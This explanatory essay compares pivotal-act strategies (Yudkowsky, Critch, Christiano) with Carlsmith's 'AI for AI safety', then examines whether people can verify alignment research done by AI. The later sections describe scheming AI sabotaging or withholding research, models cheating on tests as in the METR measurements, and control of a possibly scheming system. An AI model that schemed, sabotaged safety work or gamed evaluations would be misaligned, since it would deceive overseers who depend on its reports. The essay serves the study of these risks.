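# Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety" as an alternative to a single pivotal act

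## The case for a single pivotal act and the first objections to it

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a strategy for developing very powerful AI without a catastrophe. People would use the labor of AI systems, across many projects and institutions, to make each further step in AI development safer. The strategy is in large part an alternative to an older proposal, the pivotal act, which is a single drastic action, usually performed with a powerful AI, that removes the danger from all other AI projects. The main arguments for and against a pivotal act had appeared on AI safety researchers' web forums by the summer of 2022.

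Both camps fear loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity. Both also want alignment, which means making an AI system's motivations and behavior what its developers intend, so that it does not seek power against human interests. But even if one careful developer aligns its own system, a second developer with similar chips and much the same published research can still build an equally powerful one without taking that care, and one such system may be enough to cause loss of control for everyone. So a developer that has solved alignment for itself still has to consider what other developers might build.

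### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, defines a pivotal act as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice this means an event that settles the outcome in humanity's favor or drastically raises the odds of a good one. In casual use, the term is sometimes applied much more loosely, to almost any big move that helps.

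The entry illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards containing a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Someone deals until an ace turns up. A red ace is the good outcome and a black ace the bad one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. By this standard, curing cancer is not pivotal, and neither is making a billion dollars on the stock market. Using a limited AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them ten thousand times faster is pivotal. Those researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they would have decades or centuries to work on it without rushing.

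The definition of a pivotal act is strict because almost any project can look relevant to AI risk if its backers can argue through enough steps. Arbital's example is a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. Unemployment might slow growth, which might make countries more hostile, which might start an AI arms race, so a grant-seeker could present the paper as work on human survival.

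A LessWrong writer who posts as Raemon defended the strict sense in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), after seeing people apply the term to anything that delays advanced AI by years or decades. One commenter proposed that a delay can count as pivotal if it comes with a second plan that uses the time to reach a lasting solution. If that plan needs six years, a six-year delay is enough. Another commenter wanted to drop the term altogether, arguing that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mostly through many layers of defense and only rarely through one heroic intervention. The reply was that one cannot tell from general rules about complex systems when an exception will arrive, and advanced AI may well be the exception.

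The definition of "pivotal" matters because it affects which actions people pursue. Eighty actions that each turn one percent of the deck red would also take it from 10% red to 90% red, but none of them would count as pivotal, so someone looking only for pivotal acts would reject all eighty. Defenders of the strict sense suspect that most such actions are worth nothing. If they are right, people who pursue these actions will feel busy while the risk remains.

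### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known case for a pivotal act is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on alignment. The piece is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone.

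The argument begins with how quickly others catch up. GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too, followed by weaker and weaker ones. He thinks that an agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

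Building a harmless AI and stopping there therefore does not help. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is also harmless but would not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later.

So the leader has to act on the others soon, while only one or a few actors have AGI. That action is the pivotal act, and Yudkowsky's example of one is "burn all GPUs." The phrase has caused confusion, but he says he does not advocate doing it. An AI that sent out microscopic machines to hunt down every GPU would be needlessly hard to align, because it would have to work in a very complicated environment. He offers the example as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of whatever the real act would be. He says all the known candidates lie outside the Overton window (the range of ideas that people treat as respectable in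 public), so he uses one that he can disown. The example is also a way to test alignment proposals. When asked how their proposal would align a system strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs, many people turn out to have been describing systems much too weak to do that.

The last step matters most for Carlsmith. Yudkowsky argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too limited to be dangerous could not carry out some gentler act that still stops everyone else. If the act were within human power, people could do it today. In his view they can't, because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them. The act must therefore be something people could not work out or accomplish by themselves. Of a system able to prevent AGI everywhere, against resistance, he writes that "nothing which can do that is passively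 safe in virtue of its weakness". He says that letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments, for example, would be "cool" but would not delay the end of the world.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea of building a system that can perform the pivotal act and nothing else, because whatever method an AI learns for driving red cars will also drive blue cars, and the same holds for more alarming skills. He compares running such an AI to running a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design actively keeps it so. The operators also could not learn from a thousand failed attempts at a task like burning all GPUs. He would accept an AGI that performs the pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods are not on course to deliver even that.

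The early steps of this argument are estimates, and a reader might put the two years or the five actors quite differently without changing much. The claim that no weak act exists has less support than its tone suggests. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect it, which is that equally capable opponents would resist, and he reports that people have searched for a counterexample and found none. This is some evidence, but only about single acts. A thousand weak acts, none of them pivotal, could in principle add up to the same protection. To rule this out, he needs the further claim that weak measures do not add up to enough in the time available, which his examples illustrate but do not establish.

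### Critch: the plan frightens the neighbors

Two replies that Carlsmith later drew on appeared within two weeks. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that there are no pivotal weak acts, and takes this as a reason to give up on pivotal acts. He argues that if a single actor can save the world only by using something extremely dangerous, nobody should encourage single actors to try.

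Critch's main complaint is about the harm that planning a pivotal act does before anyone carries it out. An institution has to intend to perform the act, possibly for years, and other people will notice. If a laboratory plans to burn the world's GPUs, its rivals have reason to fear that it will destroy the world by mistake. They become more desperate to build AGI first and perform a pivotal act of their own, so the plan intensifies the race it was supposed to end. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders for the greater good. Critch suggests that their own chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against the company.

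Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he objects to one agent bringing about all of it. He calls his alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about a change as large as a pivotal act, piece by piece.

Critch illustrates the difference with an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters stands ready to disable any hardware that appears to be running rogue AI. If a single institution built this system and imposed it on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each contributed a part of the same system, for example with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. He expects the process to be safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and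 easier because it does not keep alarming people about somebody's plan to remake the world alone.

The point about intentions is strong, and the "no weak acts" argument doesn't answer it. But Critch doesn't compare the two routes' odds of success. He concedes that the distributed route means solving "a ton of coordination problems" and says he is not predicting success. Someone as pessimistic about governments as Yudkowsky could accept every drawback Critch lists and still prefer the pivotal act, on the grounds that it has a small chance of working and the distributed route has none.

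### Christiano: no act needs to be pivotal

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in response to *AGI Ruin*. He begins with a long list of agreements, including that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity and that "don't build it" is a hard policy to coordinate on, but he rejects the pivotal act.

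His alternative is that aligned AI systems reduce the risk in several ordinary ways at once, none of which has to be decisive for the total effect to be large. They can advance alignment research. They can produce convincing demonstrations that unaligned AI is dangerous, which might persuade people who do not believe it now. They can also use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have exploited to grow explosively. An AI that goes wrong once capable, well-behaved AI systems are widespread has fewer of these opportunities than one that arrives first.

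The case for a single pivotal act depends on assumptions about how AI develops. Yudkowsky's scenarios tend to feature one system that can build nanotechnology and overpower everybody, in a world otherwise much like the present. Christiano finds that very unlikely. He argues that by the time such a system exists, slightly weaker ones will already have transformed human research and development, or else will have killed people in some more mundane way. If he is right, a lone leader may never have to choose between one enormous act and certain doom. He also expressly rejects the view that useful AI is already dangerous.

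Christiano also objects to the politics. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require a laboratory to gain overwhelming hard power and then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how forcefully governments would respond. He argues that someone would have to be extremely confident that ordinary policy influence will fail before preferring this route. He admits that strict limits on computing would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he considers them much more likely than Yudkowsky considers humanity's survival.

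Christiano describes these disagreements as "mostly stated without argument". He does not estimate how much risk each route would remove, or show that the routes together would restrain a developer who ignores the research and is unmoved by the demonstrations. He also concedes to Yudkowsky that if humans fail to solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI systems would succeed.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Critch

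Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Critch's post, focusing on the immune system. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what sort of violence a country would face if it refused to submit its computers for monitoring. He called the operators a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether anyone was quite sure that it would stay friendly to its citizens. He had said "burn all GPUs", he explained, "to be frank about these things being scary". He argued that a plan sounds less scary when its author leaves the process vague, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal really was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

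This reply to Critch's argument is incomplete. It does not address the claim that an openly hostile plan makes rivals race, and Critch had said that he was setting aside whether his example would really make the world safe. It is still a sound criticism of the example. Other commenters raised further problems. One pointed out that a pulse emitter of this kind is probably a missile with a special warhead, so every false alarm means a launch. This raises the question of whether a system in the United States would fire at a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Another commenter worried that software able to recognize rogue AI across the whole internet would have to be so complicated that a rogue AI could hack it.

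Spreading the work over many institutions changes who applies the force and how others feel about it, but force may still be needed. Anyone who proposes an alternative to the pivotal act has to say who would detect the last developer who refuses to cooperate, who would have the authority to intervene, and by what means. If they rely on AI for the monitoring or enforcement, they also have to explain why that AI is safe to trust with the job, which was Yudkowsky's original question.

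The demand also applies to Yudkowsky's own side. He describes "burn all GPUs" as a stand-in, and *AGI Ruin* does not name the act he would actually choose. The demand still applies if the aim is only to stop AI development. In 2025 Carlsmith understood MIRI's leaders to favor something like a sustained global pause, long enough for scientists to find ways of enhancing human researchers. Such a pause would also require someone to monitor the world's computers and a way to deal with any country that refuses to take part.

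## Carlsmith's alternative: many AI-assisted improvements in safety

Carlsmith set out the model behind his strategy in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), which appeared a few days before *AI for AI safety*. He considers two outcomes acceptable, and humanity avoids loss of control in both. In "victory", humanity also gains access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In "costly non-failure", it gives up some of those benefits, for instance by never building superintelligent agents. He prefers victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

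### The problem and the response

Carlsmith separates how hard the problem is from how well people respond to it. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that nobody gets to choose. Examples are which training methods lead to scheming (an AI's deliberate pretence of good behavior in order to gain power later) and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping its AI's reasoning readable to humans. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which our civilization would reach one of the two acceptable outcomes. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over all the possible problem profiles:

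P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure, given that profile)

On this accounting, a measure can be worth taking even if it helps only in some cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem has a 60% chance of being fairly easy. A measure that raises the chance of success in the easy case from 80% to 90% adds six percentage points to the overall chance of success, even if it does nothing in the hard cases. The measure would not count as a pivotal act in the strict sense.

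Carlsmith therefore wants to raise competence wherever extra effort helps most, and warns against designing everything around the worst case. His example is a world where a sudden breakthrough lets everybody turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that can easily take over. People who plan mainly for that world may favor highly coercive global government, despite its other drawbacks. But he also thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die."

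### The frontier and the range

Carlsmith's model places AI systems on a single scale of power, which covers both what a system can do and what its developer gives it access to. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it can safely build or deploy. The developer has to keep its capability frontier within its safety range.

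Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether it manages this. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation means estimating where the frontier and the range are, and where the next step in development would put them. Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it, which holds the frontier back. He compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave partly covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation), and they need to be able to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

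He adds a catch-all category, "backdrop capacity", for things like wealth, education, the quality of institutions and the ability to resolve conflicts. These affect all three factors, but so diffusely that he doubts safety work should aim at them directly.

### What AI could do for each factor

For safety progress, Carlsmith suggests using AI to improve the world's cybersecurity. If AI labor can formally verify enough software, meaning prove mathematically that it is secure, a rogue AI would find it much harder to copy itself out of its developer's computers or break into other people's. This would extend the safety range without making any AI better behaved. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that better cybersecurity would also weaken one proposed way to restrain AI development, in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects, partly through cyberattacks.

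AI can help evaluate risks by making forecasts. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, so developers can score the AI's answers, train it on the scores and find out how far to trust it. They could then ask it what a planned training run is likely to produce.

AI could support capability restraint by helping rivals make agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Carlsmith mentions AI negotiators, monitoring mechanisms built into chips, and trustworthy inspections that protect privacy. He also lists cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, AI in the militaries that enforce the rules. He calls the military use one of the scariest applications of his strategy.

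The commenter kave pointed out that nearly all the ways the essay lists for AI to help with alignment limit what an AI can do, and very few change what it wants. Yet Carlsmith expects that such limits will eventually not be enough to contain a superintelligence, so a developer that wants to build one will also have to shape its motivations. Alignment research, which he considers the most important work to hand over to AI, covers both motivations and limits.

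### Who does the work

Current human researchers and AI systems already do some of this work. Carlsmith considers two further sources of labor that may become available, more advanced AI and "enhanced" human labor. The most powerful form of enhancement would be whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain that keeps the person's abilities and motivations. Like AI systems, emulations could run very fast and in large numbers, which other routes, such as biological enhancement or brain-computer interfaces, would not allow.

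People who favor enhanced humans usually argue that human motivations are a safer starting point than an AI's, but Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. He argues that people are fairly comfortable living among other humans mainly because no individual has the option of taking over, and that there is little historical evidence that humans turn down such an option when it is likely to work. Enhanced humans might well have that option. He adds that humans may be reasonably nice by default but are not especially willing to let others shut them down or modify them, as some blueprints for safe AI require. If he is right, replacing AI labor with enhanced human labor would leave much of the original problem unsolved.

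### Two feedback loops

*AI for AI safety* considers how this model changes over time. Carlsmith thinks the scariest scenarios involve an "AI capabilities feedback loop", in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable, and those systems do the research faster and better. The frontier may then move past the safety range before anyone can respond.

Carlsmith wants people to build a second loop, the "AI safety feedback loop", alongside the capabilities loop. Developers use the AI systems they can already use safely to improve the security factors. This lets them safely use more capable systems, which are in turn better at safety work. The safety loop can outpace the capabilities loop, so that the safety range grows at least as fast as the capability frontier. It can also restrain the capabilities loop, when better risk evaluation and coordination allow people to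 hold the frontier back.

Carlsmith's main argument for the strategy is that, without the second loop, capabilities research could draw on enormous amounts of AI labor while safety research had to wait for humans. The frontier would then soon leave the range unless people held it back for a long time. He doubts they will, so he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labor before making a very serious effort to use it.

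Much depends on the two speeds. For example, using invented numbers, a developer's frontier might start at 10 and its safety range at 14, leaving a margin of 4.

| Invented case | Frontier gains per round | Range gains per round | Margin after three rounds | Frontier passes the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work relies on humans | 3 | 1 | −2 | in round 3 |
| AI labor speeds up safety work | 3 | 3 | 4 | never |
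| Restraint slows the frontier | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | in round 9 |

The margin after n rounds is 4 − n × (frontier gain − range gain). In the first case, the frontier and the range are level at 16 after round 2, and the frontier leads by 19 to 17 after round 3. If AI labor triples the range's gain, the margin stays at 4 indefinitely. If restraint halves the frontier's gain, the frontier passes the range six rounds later, at 23.5 against 23 after round 9, unless somebody uses the extra rounds to speed up safety work or slow the frontier further.

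Risk evaluation matters here too. Suppose the developer in the first case overestimates its range by 3. After round 3, it believes its range is 20 and sees that its frontier is at 19, so it continues, although it is already 2 beyond what it can handle.

In a real feedback loop, the gains would grow rather than stay constant. The table also leaves out a drawback of restraint. Carlsmith notes that if people stop the frontier from advancing, the safety loop does not get more capable AI to work with, so it stalls as a loop, even though existing systems can continue their safety work. He also worries that AI may become good at capabilities research long before it becomes good at safety research, and that companies may not spend enough on safety research. Either problem would keep the range's gain closer to the first row than to the second.

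### Waystations

Nobody has a complete route to safe superintelligence, so Carlsmith suggests aiming at "waystations", intermediate goals from which the rest of the path becomes easier. A global pause is one and access to enhanced human labor is another. His own favorite is an automated alignment researcher, an AI that helps substantially with aligning its more advanced successors. Other candidates on his list are:

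- a way to formally verify the safety of AI systems
- a large advance in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI
- a global coalition of safety-minded actors with real power
- a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI, such as autonomous general agents, that still allows more tool-like systems.

A waystation is only useful if people have a plan for what to do once they reach it. During a pause, they still need to decide how to use the time, and if they have a working automated researcher, they still need to plan its research. People can also work toward several waystations at once. For example, a pause would give AI systems and humans more time for safety research, and AI that is good at monitoring and negotiation might make a pause easier to arrange.

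### The complaints about pivotal acts

Carlsmith treats the pivotal act as a version of AI for AI safety. Its supporters also want to develop a certain kind of AI labor first, then use it to save the world. Both approaches depend on AI that is powerful enough to make a large difference and safe enough to use, so both face the question of how to get it.

The first of Carlsmith's two complaints about the older approach is that talk of pivotal acts tends to assume that doom is the default, since otherwise the world would not need saving. This complaint has little force against Yudkowsky, who argues for that assumption at length. Carlsmith also says that one can avoid the issue by considering only the problem profiles on which doom is the default.

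Carlsmith is more concerned that thinking about single acts gives people the wrong idea of what has to improve. The security factors can improve through a very large number of undramatic actions by a very large number of people and AI systems. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He credits the point to Christiano and also refers readers to Critch.

The criticism takes up one paragraph and a few footnotes across the two essays. It does not address Yudkowsky's argument that weak measures fail, or show that many small improvements would add up to enough in time. The rest of *AI for AI safety* offers a reason they might. Christiano had listed several ways aligned AI could reduce risk, and the safety loop describes how such contributions could compound, with each improvement giving people safe access to better AI labor for making the next. A measure that looks weak by itself could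 then matter a good deal because of what it makes possible later. But this works only if AI speeds up safety work about as much as it speeds up capabilities work, which Carlsmith hopes for in the two March essays but does not demonstrate.

### Stopping the other developers

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act started from the other developers, and Carlsmith agrees that they are a problem. In his model, each developer has its own frontier and its own range. In the invented example, a second company could have a frontier at 8 that rises by 3 each round and a range at 9 that rises by 1. Its frontier would pass its range in the first round, reaching 11 while the range reached only 10. The first company's comfortable margin would not prevent this.

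Many small safety improvements can still help with the second company. Published alignment research and shared safety tests extend its safety range if it chooses to use them. Making the world more resistant to rogue AI extends that range even if the company doesn't care about safety, because its AI would have fewer ways to do damage if it went rogue. This is the best answer to Yudkowsky in the two essays, since it means that people could survive some careless projects and would not have to stop all of them at once.

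However, they could survive them only up to some level of capability. If limits on an AI's options will not contain a superintelligence, a hardened world will not contain one built by a careless developer, and someone has to prevent that developer from building it. Carlsmith's strategy therefore relies on capability restraint to do what the pivotal act was supposed to do. Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about who monitors the computers and what happens to a country that refuses also apply here.

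AI labor partly addresses them. It could supply better means of detection and enforcement, but it would not by itself give anyone the authority to use them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a global pause. If governments could already impose one and mainly lack the political will, he says, it is unclear how much AI labor alone would help. He thinks it could at least make a meaningful difference by improving understanding of the risks and helping to find deals that all sides can accept and enforce.

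Carlsmith turns to AI labor partly because he thinks a long global pause would be very hard to achieve, but his strategy still needs restraint for the developers that this labor doesn't reach. He says restraint remains extremely important even if AI turns out to be good at alignment research, especially if alignment is hard. The strategy may require much less restraint than a permanent worldwide ban, but he doesn't estimate how much. In a footnote, he also lists the worry that "AI for AI safety" will give companies an excuse to press ahead with dangerous systems and draw attention away from restraint.

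### Do the categories describe AI or the debate about it?

The sharpest criticism in the comments under *AI for AI safety* came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth). Kave had praised the essay's "taxonomies of the space of worries and orientations". Wentworth agreed with that description and wrote that it helped him see why the essay had annoyed him. He argued that the categories sort what people currently say about using AI for safety, which reflects social dynamics only loosely connected to how future AI systems will behave.

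In *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking* (2025), Wentworth explains the general distinction behind this and recommends asking which world a thought is about. A news article on the expert consensus is about social reality, which often matches physical reality but does not have to. He says one can reason usefully about a consensus if one also checks whether the process that produced it tends to track the physical facts.

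Wentworth thought the last part of the essay was the most out of touch with reality. It lists three main "objections": that people will be unable to evaluate AI's safety work, that AI systems will sabotage it, and that any AI able to help will already be able to take over. Wentworth would have asked how the strategy might actually fail. Carlsmith accepted that his series risked leaning too heavily on the existing debate, and agreed that it is generally better to discuss failures than objections. But he replied that this was a point about wording, and asked whether the section had missed anything of substance or got anything wrong. His reply is fair for these three objections, since each describes something that could physically happen.

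Wentworth accepts the model's single scale of capability as a reasonable simplification. He also accepts separating risk evaluation from the other factors, because working out what is true is often a separate task from deciding what to do. His more specific criticisms of the model are mostly about the safety range. It could mean the most capable AI that a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, which he thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done in a new field. Or it could mean the most capable AI that the company would manage safely given how it really operates. He also asks whose frontier and whose range the model is about, who evaluates the risks, and how the results reach the people who make decisions. He sees no good reason to treat the frontier and the range as separate quantities, since most actions probably affect both.

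Carlsmith answered that *Paths and waystations* already discusses multiple actors, and that one of its footnotes lists many of the complications he had left out, including the gap between being able to develop an AI safely and actually doing so. He had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. He was content to leave open who does the evaluating, and he found it natural to picture risk growing as the frontier advances while people working on safety try to keep up. He considered the choice between such frameworks partly a matter of taste, and he invited Wentworth to propose a better one.

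Two of Wentworth's points can change the model's results. Suppose the developer in the invented example has a range of 14 when it does everything right but only 11 given its real habits. With the lower range, the frontier passes it in round 1 instead of round 3, so anyone who applies the model has to say which range they mean. The point about separate quantities affects the safety loop, because research that makes AI safer often makes it more useful too, which Carlsmith also lists as a worry. If AI labor raises the range's gain to 3 but also raises the frontier's gain to 4, the margin shrinks instead of holding steady, and the frontier passes the range in round 5.

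## Can people verify safety work done by AI?

The safety feedback loop depends on AI labor that people can trust, but alignment research is hard to check. Developers train an AI partly by scoring its attempts. If they can't tell good alignment research from bad, they will reward work that merely looks good. Careful review afterwards won't fix this, because the reviewers have the same weaknesses as the scorers. A developer could end up with a persuasive case that its next system is safe and no way to tell whether it is right.

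Yudkowsky uses his own long dispute with Christiano to argue that people would struggle to verify safety work done by AI. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, he says that the effective altruism movement has spent ten years arguing about which of the two to believe. Both are human and, by his account, honest, yet observers still can't tell who is right. With AI, he says, people would be checking the results of aliens "who are possibly lying".

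### Errors without lying

The objection applies even if the AI isn't lying. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set sabotage aside and consider a developer that uses each generation of AI to help judge whether the next one is scheming. The developer can't safely give a possibly misaligned AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much this evidence reveals about the new system. Experts often disagree about such questions, and their judgment can be systematically wrong.

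The developer also has to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI starts with a 50% chance of being a schemer, and that ten papers each report a result three times as likely from a safe AI as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds in favor of safety are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 0.1 × 50% = 5%, nearly 3,000 times higher than if the papers were independent, even though none of them contains a mistake.

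Human researchers have these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect them to be worse with AI. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as storing a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can write papers faster than anyone can review them. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes an error, but in AI safety the developer may deploy a misaligned system before that happens.

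The paper describes what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it would. People caught the failures it cites in current models, and it concedes that many of these are still fairly easy to catch.

### Gaming the test and sabotage

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith distinguishes deliberate sabotage from failures that can occur when an AI isn't scheming. Such an AI may flatter its evaluators' biases, get a good score in a way the developers didn't intend, or produce work that leaves readers with no idea what to think.

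When an AI cheats on a test, even simple measurements can become unreliable. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, in hours of human work. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

A scheming AI would be harder to deal with because it could plan to stay undetected well after the evaluation ends. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. A manager can use ordinary checks when worried about mistakes or about an employee angling for a good performance review, but needs much stricter ones if they suspect the employee wants the company to fail. The good record of fields like physics and biology is less reassuring here because their reviewers have rarely faced many saboteurs. A schemer could also withhold good research it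 could do, and checking its output would not by itself reveal what was missing.

### A lower target than superintelligence

Carlsmith replies that people should first aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He takes the idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for humans to align a superintelligence by themselves, but now thinks this was the wrong question.

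An aligned superintelligence could do this research, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP first and then use its help. They might also be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith accepts that someone could dispute how much easier the MVP is to build, since most of the difficulty might lie in getting trustworthy research out of an AI at all. He is skeptical of that view because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own.

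He also expects that any AI capable of causing loss of control would be capable of top-level alignment research. The problem is then elicitation, meaning safely getting the AI to do the work as well as it can. An alignment MVP may still need people to supervise it and step in when they spot a problem.

With this target, reviewers have to recognize research as good as the best human work, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's arguments. Yudkowsky's remark still applies, though, because humans disagree about which human alignment research is good. Carlsmith acknowledges that this raises the question of whose top experts the AI should match. He adds that if the disagreement would persist after much more research, even an alignment MVP might not be enough, because decision-makers could still be wrong. That would be just as bad for a humans-only approach, so it is a reason for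 pessimism about alignment in general and only partly an objection to using AI.

### Judging the output and the process

People can evaluate a piece of work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. Someone assessing a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most evaluation mixes the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The detective would have much less reason to believe the same alibi from a superintelligence, which could have invented it.

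AI can help people judge the output. Developers can split a hard question into smaller ones, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Both are forms of "scalable oversight". Carlsmith doubts that they work for every task. For example, a large team of typical online gig workers probably couldn't assess new work in string theory, however well somebody divided it up. Bowkis and colleagues add that current methods don't handle the ten-papers problem well. Each smaller question yields a probability, and someone still has to work out how those probabilities depend on one another.

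Judging the process means using an AI's behavior on work people can check to predict its behavior on work they can't. Developers might train an AI on easy physics problems, see whether it works honestly on medium ones, and use the result to estimate how it will handle problems too hard for them to check. They can also try to see what the AI is thinking, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

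A scheming AI could deliberately behave well on the problems people can check, so this kind of evidence is much weaker unless developers can rule out scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even without scheming, nobody can confirm the prediction directly, because people can't check the answers to the hard problems.

### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith then divides research by how people evaluate it.

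| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Metric-driven ("number go up") | They see whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Empirical ("normal science") | They run experiments, test predictions and check mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden goal in a model |
| Conceptual | They think and argue about it | Identifying a new kind of threat, or building an overall case that a system is safe |

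The division depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could test it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two rows. Humans have a good record of judging empirical science, and alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study, since they can look inside a model and rerun experiments at computer speed. Companies also want AI to do research in biology and other sciences, which gives them a commercial reason to solve similar evaluation problems. But he cautions that a mistake in a safety case may leave no second chance, whereas one in capabilities research usually results in a failed training run. Companies may also solve the evaluation problems too late, or with AI that is much more likely to scheme.

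Carlsmith is much more pessimistic about the last row, conceptual research. Philosophers and people who forecast the distant future still disagree about basic questions, and he thinks people are poor at judging such work. He therefore proposes automating empirical and formally checkable research first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which forms of AI assistance help people find them. They could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reach the same results. They could run a similar test with forecasts of events that happened after the training data ends.

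This sounds circular, because the empirical work might require conceptual advances. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't need to do a lot of new physics to build an AI that does physics. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building an alignment MVP mainly takes more of the empirical research people already do. He admits that he might be wrong, and that even the safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual.

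That admission matters more than the essay suggests. Carlsmith defines research as conceptual when nobody can test the answer before they need it. An experiment on today's model may be ordinary science, but using it to predict how a more powerful model will behave often isn't, and a developer has to make that prediction before every large step. Carlsmith would answer that people make sound predictions about untested situations all the time. Before he hands his friend Bob a knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. But he already knows a lot about people like Bob, and developers would have to learn enough about a new kind of AI to justify the same confidence.

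### If the AI is scheming

Carlsmith has three responses to the possibility of sabotage. One is that the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research might not scheme. He thought the models of early 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, and if capable research systems arrived soon, developers might build them in much the same way. An AI can also contribute to a long research program by working only on short, limited tasks, so it may not need the long-term goals that scheming requires.

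If scheming does arise, developers might detect it and train AI systems that don't scheme, using less capable AI to help with the research. Carlsmith's last option is to get useful work out of an AI that may be scheming. Developers would check its output very strictly, push it to perform at its full ability and block other dangerous actions. He calls this scary and says developers should first look for a different plan. If they tried it anyway, he would want the work used to rule out scheming as soon as possible.

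The last option depends almost entirely on judging the output, because a schemer could fake the other evidence. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about getting empirical work than conceptual work from such an AI. Conceptual research is the weak point in his plan even if the AI isn't scheming.

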